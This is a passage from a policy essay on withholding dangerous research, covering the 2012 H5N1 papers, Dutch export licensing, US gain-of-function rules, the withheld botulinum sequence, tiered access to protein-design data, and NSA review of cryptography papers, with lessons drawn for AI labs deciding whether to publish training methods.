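The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable anyone to do harm in the near future, because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's mutations did appear to produce such a virus. The experiments had used few ferrets, so the evidence was consistent with both views. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that funded the research, blamed some of the public alarm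 on a misunderstanding, since ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died. Inglesby pointed out that the virus still killed ferrets when researchers infected them directly, and said he had seen no public evidence that it would be milder in people than ordinary H5N1.

Members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped that knowing the mutations would help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and that looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. Inglesby added that few countries analysed virus genes quickly enough to use the information, and that officials would cull an infected flock whatever mutations they found. Fauci objected that the benefits of basic research often emerge only gradually, which is a good reason to do the research but a weaker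 one to publish every detail immediately.

The board also heard a classified briefing from US intelligence officials. Keim said many members left with the impression that full publication would add little to the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers could damage fragile international agreements on flu. The members, mostly academic scientists, couldn't examine the evidence behind this assessment, but Keim thought it had greatly influenced their decisions.

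Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, called the briefing close to useless. In a leaked letter, described in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he accused NIH officials of designing the meeting to produce the result it did. He objected that the technical experts worked in the same field as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the decision would affect their own research, and that nobody from frontline H5N1 control had spoken. NIH denied the charge, and an official replied that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and had not commented on it, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

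Keim conceded that the witnesses were biased, but argued that scientists are used to picking apart other people's work and that the board had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. This is a reasonable defence of how the board judged the science, but it doesn't apply to the intelligence briefing, which members had to take on trust.

### Why redaction failed

The board based its second decision partly on the danger and partly on which options were still open. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that in the autumn officials had led members to believe the government could share the details selectively. By March they were telling members that legal and security problems made this impossible, which left only the options of publishing everything or nothing. Another member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study,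 Two Paths* that there was no good international system for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on."

Export law made it harder to restrict the results. The US exempts basic research from its export controls on condition that researchers share it openly. When the two teams agreed to restrict their results, they lost the exemption and needed licences to show the details to colleagues abroad. The American and Dutch governments had to issue special licences so that foreign experts could read the revised papers at the March meeting, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies. These arrangements may be manageable for one meeting, but they would hardly work for flu laboratories all over the world.

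Secrecy could also have made it harder for researchers to get the viruses they needed to study. In 2011 the WHO's member states agreed to share samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses in return for a share in the benefits of the research. Some of those countries might have seen redaction as a breach of the deal and stopped sending samples. The board had tried to preserve the public health value of the research by releasing its conclusions, but a government that withheld samples could have made the virus harder to monitor.

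Someone would also have had to decide who qualified for access, check their credentials, send them the information securely, and deal with leaks. The experts in Geneva saw no way to set this up quickly. They doubted that redaction would achieve much, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. But redaction might still have stopped less skilled people, and Osterholm complained that the board had heard no unbiased account of how much skill the experiments now required.

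Restricted access could still work. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, since the government already vets scientists who handle certain dangerous germs. In March, even as it recommended publication, the board urged the government to build a system for restricted access soon, because it expected more results that only some people should see. Restricting access would be easier for an AI lab in one respect, because the lab might need to show a training method to only a few dozen safety reviewers, whereas the details of a flu virus could matter to health officials in every country with infected poultry. But the lab would still have to choose the reviewers and settle the legal terms before promising them access.

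Journals may also be less cooperative next time. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment, which favoured full publication, and its editors announced that they wouldn't consider redacting key details from any future paper or limiting those details to selected readers. The editors of *Science*, however, supported an international system for restricted access.

It is hard to say how much the failure of redaction changed the result, because the board never disclosed how it weighed its reasons. The vote for Kawaoka's paper was unanimous, so the board might have approved it anyway. Imperiale's and Berns's accounts suggest that some members voted to publish Fouchier's paper because redaction, the option they had preferred, was no longer available.

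### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government did have legal power over Fouchier's paper, because European export rules cover knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Many officials wanted to block publication outright, but no law allowed them to, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that on 7 March 2012 the health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send the details outside the European Union.

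The rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier said the exemption applied. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who followed the case closely, noted that Fouchier had at other times described the work as a search for ways to prevent or treat bird flu, which sounds more like applied research. Van der Bruggen also wondered whether purely fundamental research still existed in the life sciences, since researchers now think about applications from the start. The case therefore depended on whether the research was fundamental or applied, which had little to do with how dangerous the paper was.

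In April, Fouchier said he planned to submit the paper without an export licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). The possible penalty was up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence that same month. The licence requirement held back nothing but caused some delay. Fouchier had told the US broadcaster NPR that export control was the reason *Science* still didn't have the revised manuscript.

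Erasmus Medical Center then took the government to court over the principle. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to require a licence. Fouchier was "stunned", according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). The ruling meant similar Dutch studies would also need permits, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported.

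An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds in mid-2015. It held that Erasmus had no grounds for complaint because it had received its licence, so the Haarlem court should not have heard the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could require a licence for a scientific paper. The government saw the outcome as vindicating its approach. Van der Bruggen's *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), a presentation given that August, described the legal basis as still unclear.

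In practice, most people assumed that the licence requirement still applied. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist who objected should sue before applying for a licence, but such a case could take years, and the paper would have to wait. The rules were also strange in that a scientist might need no licence to publish in a Dutch journal, even though foreigners could read the article within minutes. And Fouchier had announced the first results at a conference in Malta before anyone asked for a licence.

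The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a small permanent board to advise researchers on such risks from the start of a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the academy, objected that both offices belonged to the government and so weren't independent.

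### What the review achieved

The American review was meant to keep the details from people who might misuse them, but it delayed their publication by a few months. *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, more than four months after the government relayed the board's advice, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The main finding had been public since September 2011, so the delay affected only the details.

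The authors used the time to clarify their results, which helped correct the impression that the airborne virus had killed ferrets. Defenders gained much less, because a few months was too short to build the surveillance systems that Inglesby thought countries would need before they could use knowledge of the mutations.

The dispute helped produce a new policy. In late March 2012 the US government told its agencies to check whether the life science research they funded could be put to dangerous uses. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 especially dangerous germs and toxins. Fauci's institute went through 381 of its outside grants and contracts and found ten that raised serious concerns, seven of them on flu. Epstein argues that the policy would have caught the two H5N1 projects at the proposal stage. But the board had already recommended in 2007 that such research go through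 a review process. If the government had acted on that advice sooner, officials could have discussed the risks before anyone made the viruses.

Keim and many others thought the review had come too late. The board had to judge two complicated papers on a tight schedule, after the experiments were finished and several people outside the laboratories had read the results. NIH hadn't recognised the danger until the researchers submitted their manuscripts, even though it had funded the research to find out what would make H5N1 more transmissible.

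Early review can't catch everything, because scientists don't know what they will find. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's team was surprised by its success. Fouchier seems to have followed all the existing rules, and they hadn't stopped the project. He had even sat on the advisory board for a 2007 Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, which encouraged scientists to think about the risks but didn't tell them which experiments to avoid. Van der Bruggen and other experts therefore wanted reviewers to look at a project when scientists applied for funding and again as the results came in.

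Safety, rather than commercial advantage, seems to have been the reason for withholding the details. The board had no product to protect, and the researchers wanted to publish. The conflicts of interest mostly favoured publication. The researchers stood to gain from papers in famous journals, and NIH, which organised the board's second meeting, had funded the work under review. Keim told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that future reviews would need "external eyes" because of such conflicts. An AI lab that reviews its own papers usually has a conflict that favours secrecy instead.

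### What the moratorium achieved

The moratorium addressed a different danger, that a virus might escape from the laboratory that made it. Halting experiments reduces this risk while the halt lasts, whereas keeping a method from a journal's readers does not. Inglesby told the senators that researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and China had accidentally infected themselves with SARS, and that the flu outbreak of 1977 had probably begun with a laboratory escape.

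The board's members had compared the situation to the 1970s, when biologists suspended some genetic engineering experiments until they could agree on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The flu researchers stopped only after two teams had made the worrying viruses, but they could still prevent others from making more, or from doing so in less secure laboratories.

The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year. Late in 2012 three leading flu researchers called for an end to it, saying that the conditions for restarting "have been met in some countries" and were nearly met in others. In January 2013 the group, made up of scientists who wanted to do the experiments, decided it was safe to resume and declared the moratorium over. Epstein notes that NIH had shown researchers a draft of new rules for funding H5N1 experiments in December but issued the final version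 only in February, after the moratorium had ended.

Laboratory rules changed less than critics had hoped. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs work at one of four biosafety levels, with level 4 the strictest. Fouchier and Kawaoka had worked at an enhanced version of level 3, and US inspectors had found that both laboratories met or exceeded the requirements. Canada reviewed the risks and decided that experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible needed level 4, but in March 2013 the US still allowed them at level 3. Requiring level 4 would have made accidents less likely, but it would also have slowed the research, because level 4 laboratories are scarce and expensive.

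The moratorium therefore gained time and led to somewhat tighter rules, but not to a common international standard. A longer one might have achieved more, though nobody could have enforced it. Inglesby had asked for an extension until researchers could show that their work would have practical benefits, and wanted governments to decide in advance whether some experiments were too dangerous to do. Fauci agreed in April 2012 that the pause should continue, but wanted to end it once laboratories understood the new policy on dangerous research.

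### The verdicts

Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, was "delighted" by the board's second decision, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Fauci defended the research and its publication, arguing that nature was more dangerous than any bioterrorist and that scientists had to keep ahead of it. He also hoped that other countries would adopt the new American approach voluntarily, as many had adopted the genetic engineering rules of the 1970s. Many Dutch scientists called even the licence requirement censorship.

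Inglesby still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper but accepted that the decision was final, and thought the argument had at least made other countries pay attention. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had voted with the minority, was less satisfied. In *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), she found that two years later there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

Osterholm's main complaint was that the board had only put off the problem. Fouchier had told members in March about another H5N1 result that wasn't in the paper under review. Osterholm expected the board to receive a manuscript on that result next, and asked how the questions it raised would be any different.

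## Biology after bird flu: funding rules, withheld sequences and restricted access

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers could only advise, and it saw them after the experiments were over. The US government now does its main checks when scientists apply for funding, so officials can refuse to fund the work.

### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014 the Obama administration suspended federal funding for some gain-of-function studies, experiments that may make a virus or bacterium more dangerous. The flu researchers' 2012 moratorium had been voluntary, but the government could enforce this pause by withholding money. The pause lasted until 2017, when a review scheme replaced it. A group at the health department then weighed the risks and benefits of any proposal likely to involve an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", roughly a germ that could cause a pandemic and that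 researchers have made more dangerous.

The group reviewed four projects in about seven years, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a public record kept by the department's preparedness office. Two were bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013. The 2014 pause stopped both, and their funds went to safer work within the same grants. In 2018 the funding agency sent them to the group, which accepted them with changes to lower the risks and raise the benefits. The teams received money for the modified experiments in 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

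The group turned down the risky parts of the other two projects, which were referred to it in 2019 and 2024. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one. The department doesn't publish proposals it hasn't funded, so outsiders can't tell whether the group was right.

The reviewers had real power, since they refused the risky part of half the projects they saw. But they saw very few, partly because the funding agency decided which projects to refer. It had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, and people can disagree about which research that covers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, the government's auditor, the GAO, told the department in 2023 to define the phrase and share more about its reviews. In a 2026 audit, the GAO found that the department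 still didn't always share key information with the public.

The larger gap was that a company that took no federal funds could do the same experiments without asking anyone. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) pointed out that the government's separate rules on dual-use research had the same limit.

In 2024 the government combined these rules into a single, short-lived policy. An executive order of May 2025 defined dangerous gain-of-function research more broadly and suspended federal funding for work that might qualify, with new restrictions due within a few months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research.

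The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a list of germs to a test based on consequences. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal qualifies. An independent board reviews borderline proposals, if possible within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their project carries no such risk. If an experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose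 its federal life science funding for up to five years.

These rules address two complaints from 2012, that review came too late and that nobody reviewed the work again as results came in. They do much less about publication. Funders can attach conditions on how scientists share their results, but journal editors are told only that they "could consider" a stricter review. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping privately funded work would take a new law. Some experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

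At the end of 2026 the new system is only partly in place. Universities and other research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. ASPR lists no reviews under the new policy and promises details of the independent board later. Until the agencies issue their guidance and the board is working, the 2025 suspension stays in force, so borderline projects get no federal money.

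Funding rules would give a government little control over the big AI labs, because the labs pay for most of their research with private money. To get the same power over training methods, it would need a law, or contracts that the labs couldn't afford to lose.

### What the journals found

Journals were meant to catch potentially harmful research that funders had missed. In early 2003, a group of 32 editors, mostly American, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits to society. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collected figures on what happened next, and *Nature*'s editor gave later figures to the National Academies. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, screened grant applications in a similar way.

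| Who screened | Period | Submitted | Flagged | Refused as too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology papers | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature* | 2015–2016 | not given | 6 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, grant applications | to end of 2006 | not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, grant applications | 2009 to early 2014 | not given | 2 | 0 |

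The microbiology journals flagged about one paper in 5,300, and the Nature group flagged about one in 2,600. The Wellcome Trust did turn down the last two applications, but because of their scientific quality.

Rappert points out that reviewers flagged hardly anything after 2001, even though the US put billions of dollars into biodefence research, much of it the sort of work most likely to cause concern. Perhaps very little biology is dangerous enough to withhold, but Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who had served on the bird flu board, told the National Academies that neither editors nor reviewers had the training to recognise papers of concern. Many journals weren't looking for them either. In a survey of 400 life science journals described in *One Study, Two Paths*, only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the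 term.

Lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the microbiology society has plenty. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study*, the society's 16 journals run an automatic search for worrying keywords, assess each manuscript against a set of questions, and leave the final judgement to in-house experts. The figures also leave out some effects of screening, because they don't count authors who removed a detail before submitting or never submitted the paper.

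*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists public disputes over papers on the 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox. In each case, the editors and advisers eventually chose publication. Journal editors see a paper as late as the bird flu board did, and biologists increasingly post papers online before any journal has reviewed them. AI researchers do this routinely, so journal screening would come too late for most AI papers.

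### The missing botulinum sequence

In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. The US government stockpiles antitoxin against the seven types already known, but the team reported that the available antitoxins didn't work against the new one, which it called type H. The team left the toxin's genetic sequence out of its papers in case someone used it to make a weapon. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database, but its editors agreed to an exception. Two experts who discussed the case in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons.

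Arnon himself decided to withhold the sequence. Officials from several agencies, including the CDC (the federal public health agency) and the FBI, had met him in May 2012. But Korch (2014), a senior federal health adviser, states in a letter, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, that the government had not recommended withholding it. The California department had told reporters that the government had, and later apologised for the mistake. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that immediate release was too risky, but wanted the authors to publish everything after a year or two, once there was a treatment.

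The officials did want the bacterium itself, so that they could test the stockpiled antitoxin against it. The CDC first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). Arnon also refused other botulinum researchers. Andreas Rummel, in Germany, said Arnon had told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum. Rummel said even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. He and Eric Johnson, at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that the toxin was a new type but could not check.

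Less than a year after the CDC finally obtained the bacterium, tests in mice and on nerve cells had shown that the stockpiled antitoxin blocked the toxin, as NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that December. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and the part the immune system recognises was very similar to type A. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the published results, quotes the lead author's guess that the California team had used an older, less potent military antitoxin. Government scientists determined the sequence again from the bacterium and published it in December 2014.

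So withholding slowed the correction, though the lack of access to the bacterium probably mattered more than the lack of a sequence. The CDC waited at least two years for a sample that it could test in a few months. The sequence would have given other laboratories an early hint, because it shows the resemblance to type A.

Arnon's worry had some basis, however. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019), which Arnon co-wrote, reports that the existing antitoxin works far less well against this toxin than against ordinary type A, and that one vial might not be enough for some patients. That is a good reason to give antitoxin makers the bacterium as early as possible.

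Arnon seems to have withheld the sequence for safety. Leonard Smith, an army researcher and a friend of Arnon's, said Arnon didn't want to release information that could harm the United States. But the secrecy left Arnon's team as almost the only one able to study a major discovery. Paul Keim, who had chaired the bird flu board, praised the team for recognising the danger and the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. He also wrote that it was unethical to hold up competing researchers "for personal, professional or commercial motives". Keim thought the team could have shared the sequence confidentially. To prevent abuse of secrecy, he suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a deadline for its release.

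### How tiered access works

Ten years later, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere built something close to what Keim had described. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for parts of dangerous germs or toxins. In computer studies that began in late 2023, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that this software failed to recognise them.

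The team followed the custom in computer security of fixing a flaw before announcing it. It worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months, and published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after the companies had widely adopted the fixes. The updated programs missed only a few percent of the redesigned proteins, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). This delay achieved more than the bird flu one because there was a flaw to fix and only a limited number of companies had to fix it; the industry's main screening group has just over 40 members.

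The team's data and code could still help someone get past the software. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, who disagreed about how much to release. Some wanted everything public so that other researchers could reproduce the work, and some wanted restraint. The team published the paper openly and put the sensitive material under tiered access.

Restricted access failed in the bird flu case because nobody had built a system for it. Philip Campbell, *Nature*'s editor, later listed the questions that anyone building one would have to answer, including who holds the data, who decides who may see it, and how it stays confidential. *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz's account from Microsoft, answers most of them.

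- The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the material.
- An expert biosecurity committee decides on each request.
- Applicants give their identity, employer and intended use, and the committee admits only legitimate scientists doing relevant research.
- The material comes in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive data to the most critical software.
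- Approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.
- The research team gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for the system permanently.
- Restrictions can end when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS closes.

Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The endowment is a particularly good idea, because the custodian doesn't have to ask the researchers for money every year. The weakest part is that the restrictions end "when the risk subsides" rather than on a set date. A committee that would be blamed for an early release, but get little credit for a timely one, may well keep them longer than it needs to.

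Other groups want to use tiers more widely. Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply them to AI tools for biology, with access depending on each tool's risk. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposes restricting a narrow set of data on dangerous germs, because someone could use the data to train harmful AI models.

### Tiered access for a training method

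Horvitz offers the system as a model for dual-use research in other fields. It would be harder to apply to a training method, because the people with good reasons to see the method include the lab's competitors.

IBBIS's committee mainly has to tell scientists from impostors. A safety researcher at a rival AI lab would easily pass that test and might honestly want to study a training method's risks, but the rival would still gain from what its employee learned. A promise not to pass the material on wouldn't solve this. Unlike a large set of protein sequences, which nobody can memorise, the idea behind a training method may fit in one sentence, and the researcher can't forget it on returning to work.

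The committee would therefore have to look at applicants' jobs as well as their intentions. It could admit academics, government evaluators and nonprofit researchers who agree not to work on training at a competing lab for, say, a year. The agreement would limit their job options, since AI labs are among the main employers in their field, so the system would probably have to pay them.

Outsiders could also test a method without seeing it. A researcher could design a comparison between models trained with and without the method to find out whether it teaches them to hide their reasoning. A neutral organisation would then run the comparison, or watch the lab run it, and publish the result. The researcher would learn whether the method is dangerous but not how to use it. This would require at least one extra training run, although a small model may be enough to show the problem.

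If the method turns out to be dangerous, the lab should warn all its competitors at the same time, because they may already be using something similar. It should tell them what goes wrong and how to test for it. The lab can usually do this without giving them the full details of the method, though the warning may reveal part of the idea.

A custodian should also ask what specific harm publication could cause, and reject methods whose only danger is that they would help a competitor. Otherwise a lab could hand over a trade secret, call it an information hazard, and get credit for acting responsibly while still shutting out its rivals. Microsoft's team had much less to gain commercially from restricting data on toxins than an AI lab would from restricting its methods.

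Restrictions on a training method should also have a fixed end date, as Keim suggested for the botulinum sequence. A 90-day review, like the one planned for borderline biology projects, would take about a fifth of the 14-month head start that a threefold gain might bring, so the committee would have to work faster. After a year or so, the lab would have to publish unless the committee gave written reasons for an extension. The lab would lose fairly little by publishing then, because its rivals would have nearly caught up.

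## Government review of cryptography papers, 1975 to 1990

Between 1975 and 1990 the US government tried to control cryptography through secrecy orders, research grants and a voluntary review of papers. The reviewer was the National Security Agency (NSA), which made and broke codes itself and often knew more about the subject than the authors did, whereas the board that reviewed the bird flu papers had to guess what an attacker might do with them.

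With an older cipher, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, so they have to meet or trust a courier before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography gives each person two related keys. The owner publishes the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps the private key, which decrypts it. In RSA, the best-known version, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but researchers in the 1970s knew no practical way to recover them from the product. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

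The NSA has two jobs, intercepting foreign messages and protecting American ones. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) points out that the first has attracted far more attention. Public research threatened both. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists the government's worries. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency couldn't break, or learn that their existing ones were weak, and published ideas might help them attack American codes. The US still used some encoding machines built soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030, so a single paper could shorten the working life of a lot of equipment. But businesses were starting to send valuable data between computers and needed good codes, so too much secrecy could also harm national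 security.

### The 1977 letter

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. The NSA accepted that they had found it without using secret material but still regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. Meyer, a member, warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports, which covered cryptographic equipment and technical information about it. Officials have applied such rules even to scientific meetings inside the US, because foreigners might be in the audience, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Meyer gave only his home address,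 but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

Hellman had already asked the agency which topics to avoid, and its staff wouldn't tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought that publishing was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, the university couldn't pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also thought that a professor could survive a long court case better than a student could, so at a conference that October, Hellman presented the work of two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood on the stage.

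The government took no action, and the letter did not prevent any publication. By then the inventors of RSA had offered to send their report to anyone who mailed them a stamped envelope, and about 7,000 people asked for it.

In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they stopped private researchers from disclosing their own ideas. It thought the government might lawfully require researchers to submit papers for review if the rules were precise and included proper safeguards. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, disagreed with the first conclusion. The opinion was not public until a congressional subcommittee released it in 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

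### Secrecy orders

The government had more power over inventors who wanted a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent examiners show the defence agencies any applications that might affect national security. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. An inventor who then reveals the invention risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In the year to September 1979, the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already bore classification markings, and the other 43 covered applications that did not.

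These orders protect methods, which can be more valuable than products. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that someone given a barrel of the Navy's special hull paint could not copy it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application for the paint would fully explain how to make it.

Two secrecy orders in April 1978 made the law notorious. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device with the help of a federal grant. The order didn't tell him why the device was dangerous, how long he had to keep it secret or how to appeal. He was required to name everyone who had received his technical report, but the department's secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested, newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. The applicants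 never used the formal appeal procedure, and *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) credits the withdrawal to the university administration's contacts.

The other order went to Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had designed a $100 voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios. Time magazine reported that the NSA had offered them research contracts and then consulting work, and that they had refused both. According to the agency's internal history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), its researchers and communications security staff opposed an order. One official argued that too many similar designs were already public. The operations staff wanted secrecy, and Inman sided with them. The Patent Office withdrew the order in October, after Nicolai had accused the agency of trying to limit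 Americans' privacy. Inman later complained that the order had become a selling point for the scrambler.

Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic mistake. A middle manager had been able to request it, and nobody had the job of checking the decision. Inman set up a board of senior staff to approve future requests, and the agency cancelled 62 old orders in a single year. By 1980 it had only seven in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

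The law also had a large gap, because it covered only inventors who applied for a patent. Inman said that if Davida had simply published in a journal, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order." For the same reason, the law would not cover most AI training methods, which a lab can publish or keep as trade secrets without applying for a patent.

### The dispute over grants

The government could also influence research before there was anything to publish. In 1975 a researcher who also worked with the NSA told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, that only the NSA could legally pay for work on cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials made a similar claim to Fred Weingarten, an NSF official. He agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals but refused to accept secret reviews such as "Don't support this but I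 can't tell you why."

Reviewing proposals gave the NSA a chance to spot troublesome work early, but it missed the most important case. It approved a grant that Ronald Rivest then used to develop RSA with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. According to the agency's history, the proposal was too general for anyone to notice the threat.

In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it wouldn't fund parts of a new proposal, because the NSA wanted to pay for them itself. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Adleman called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies", and the dispute reached the front page of *The New York Times*.

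The NSF gave him the grant that December on the condition that he report any result that might need to be classified, then wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT, where Rivest worked, thought this unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. It negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981. The condition gave the government real control over publication, with a sensible deadline, but it applied only to researchers who needed government money.

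### The Public Cryptography Study Group

An internal NSA panel had given Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers and companies to cooperate. He first tried for a law like the one that controls information about nuclear weapons, but it had no chance in Congress. In a January 1979 speech, he proposed limiting any such power to a small core of critical information, requiring the government to justify each restriction in court, and compensating anyone who lost money as a result.

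The American Council on Education then brought the two sides together in the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the NSF paid for. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Baum, who had defended Davida at Milwaukee, was chairman, and Ira Michael Heyman, soon to be chancellor at Berkeley, was co-chairman. Davida represented the IEEE's computer society.

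The group first met in March 1980. Schwartz suggested that members accept on faith that public research could sometimes endanger national security, since he couldn't show them the evidence without security clearances. In May they voted 7 to 1 to consider some restraint on publication, without deciding whether to recommend it. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed the meeting, complained that few members knew much about cryptography and that some had worked as consultants for the NSA. The House Committee on Government Operations objected that nobody had given the members the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules.

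The members considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The procedure they recommended in 1981 had five steps.

1. The NSA consults the professional societies and announces which topics it wants to see.
2. An author sends the manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time.
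3. The agency promptly returns it with any changes, cuts or delays it would like, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two appointed by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal decide whether to follow the advice.

Davida wrote a dissent opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes. He had told Congress that in computer science the two were often nearly the same, because programmers could turn an abstract procedure into a working machine overnight. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that the country needed controls. His first argument applies at least as well to AI, where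 turning a written training method into a working model takes only some code and a lot of chips.

### What voluntary review achieved

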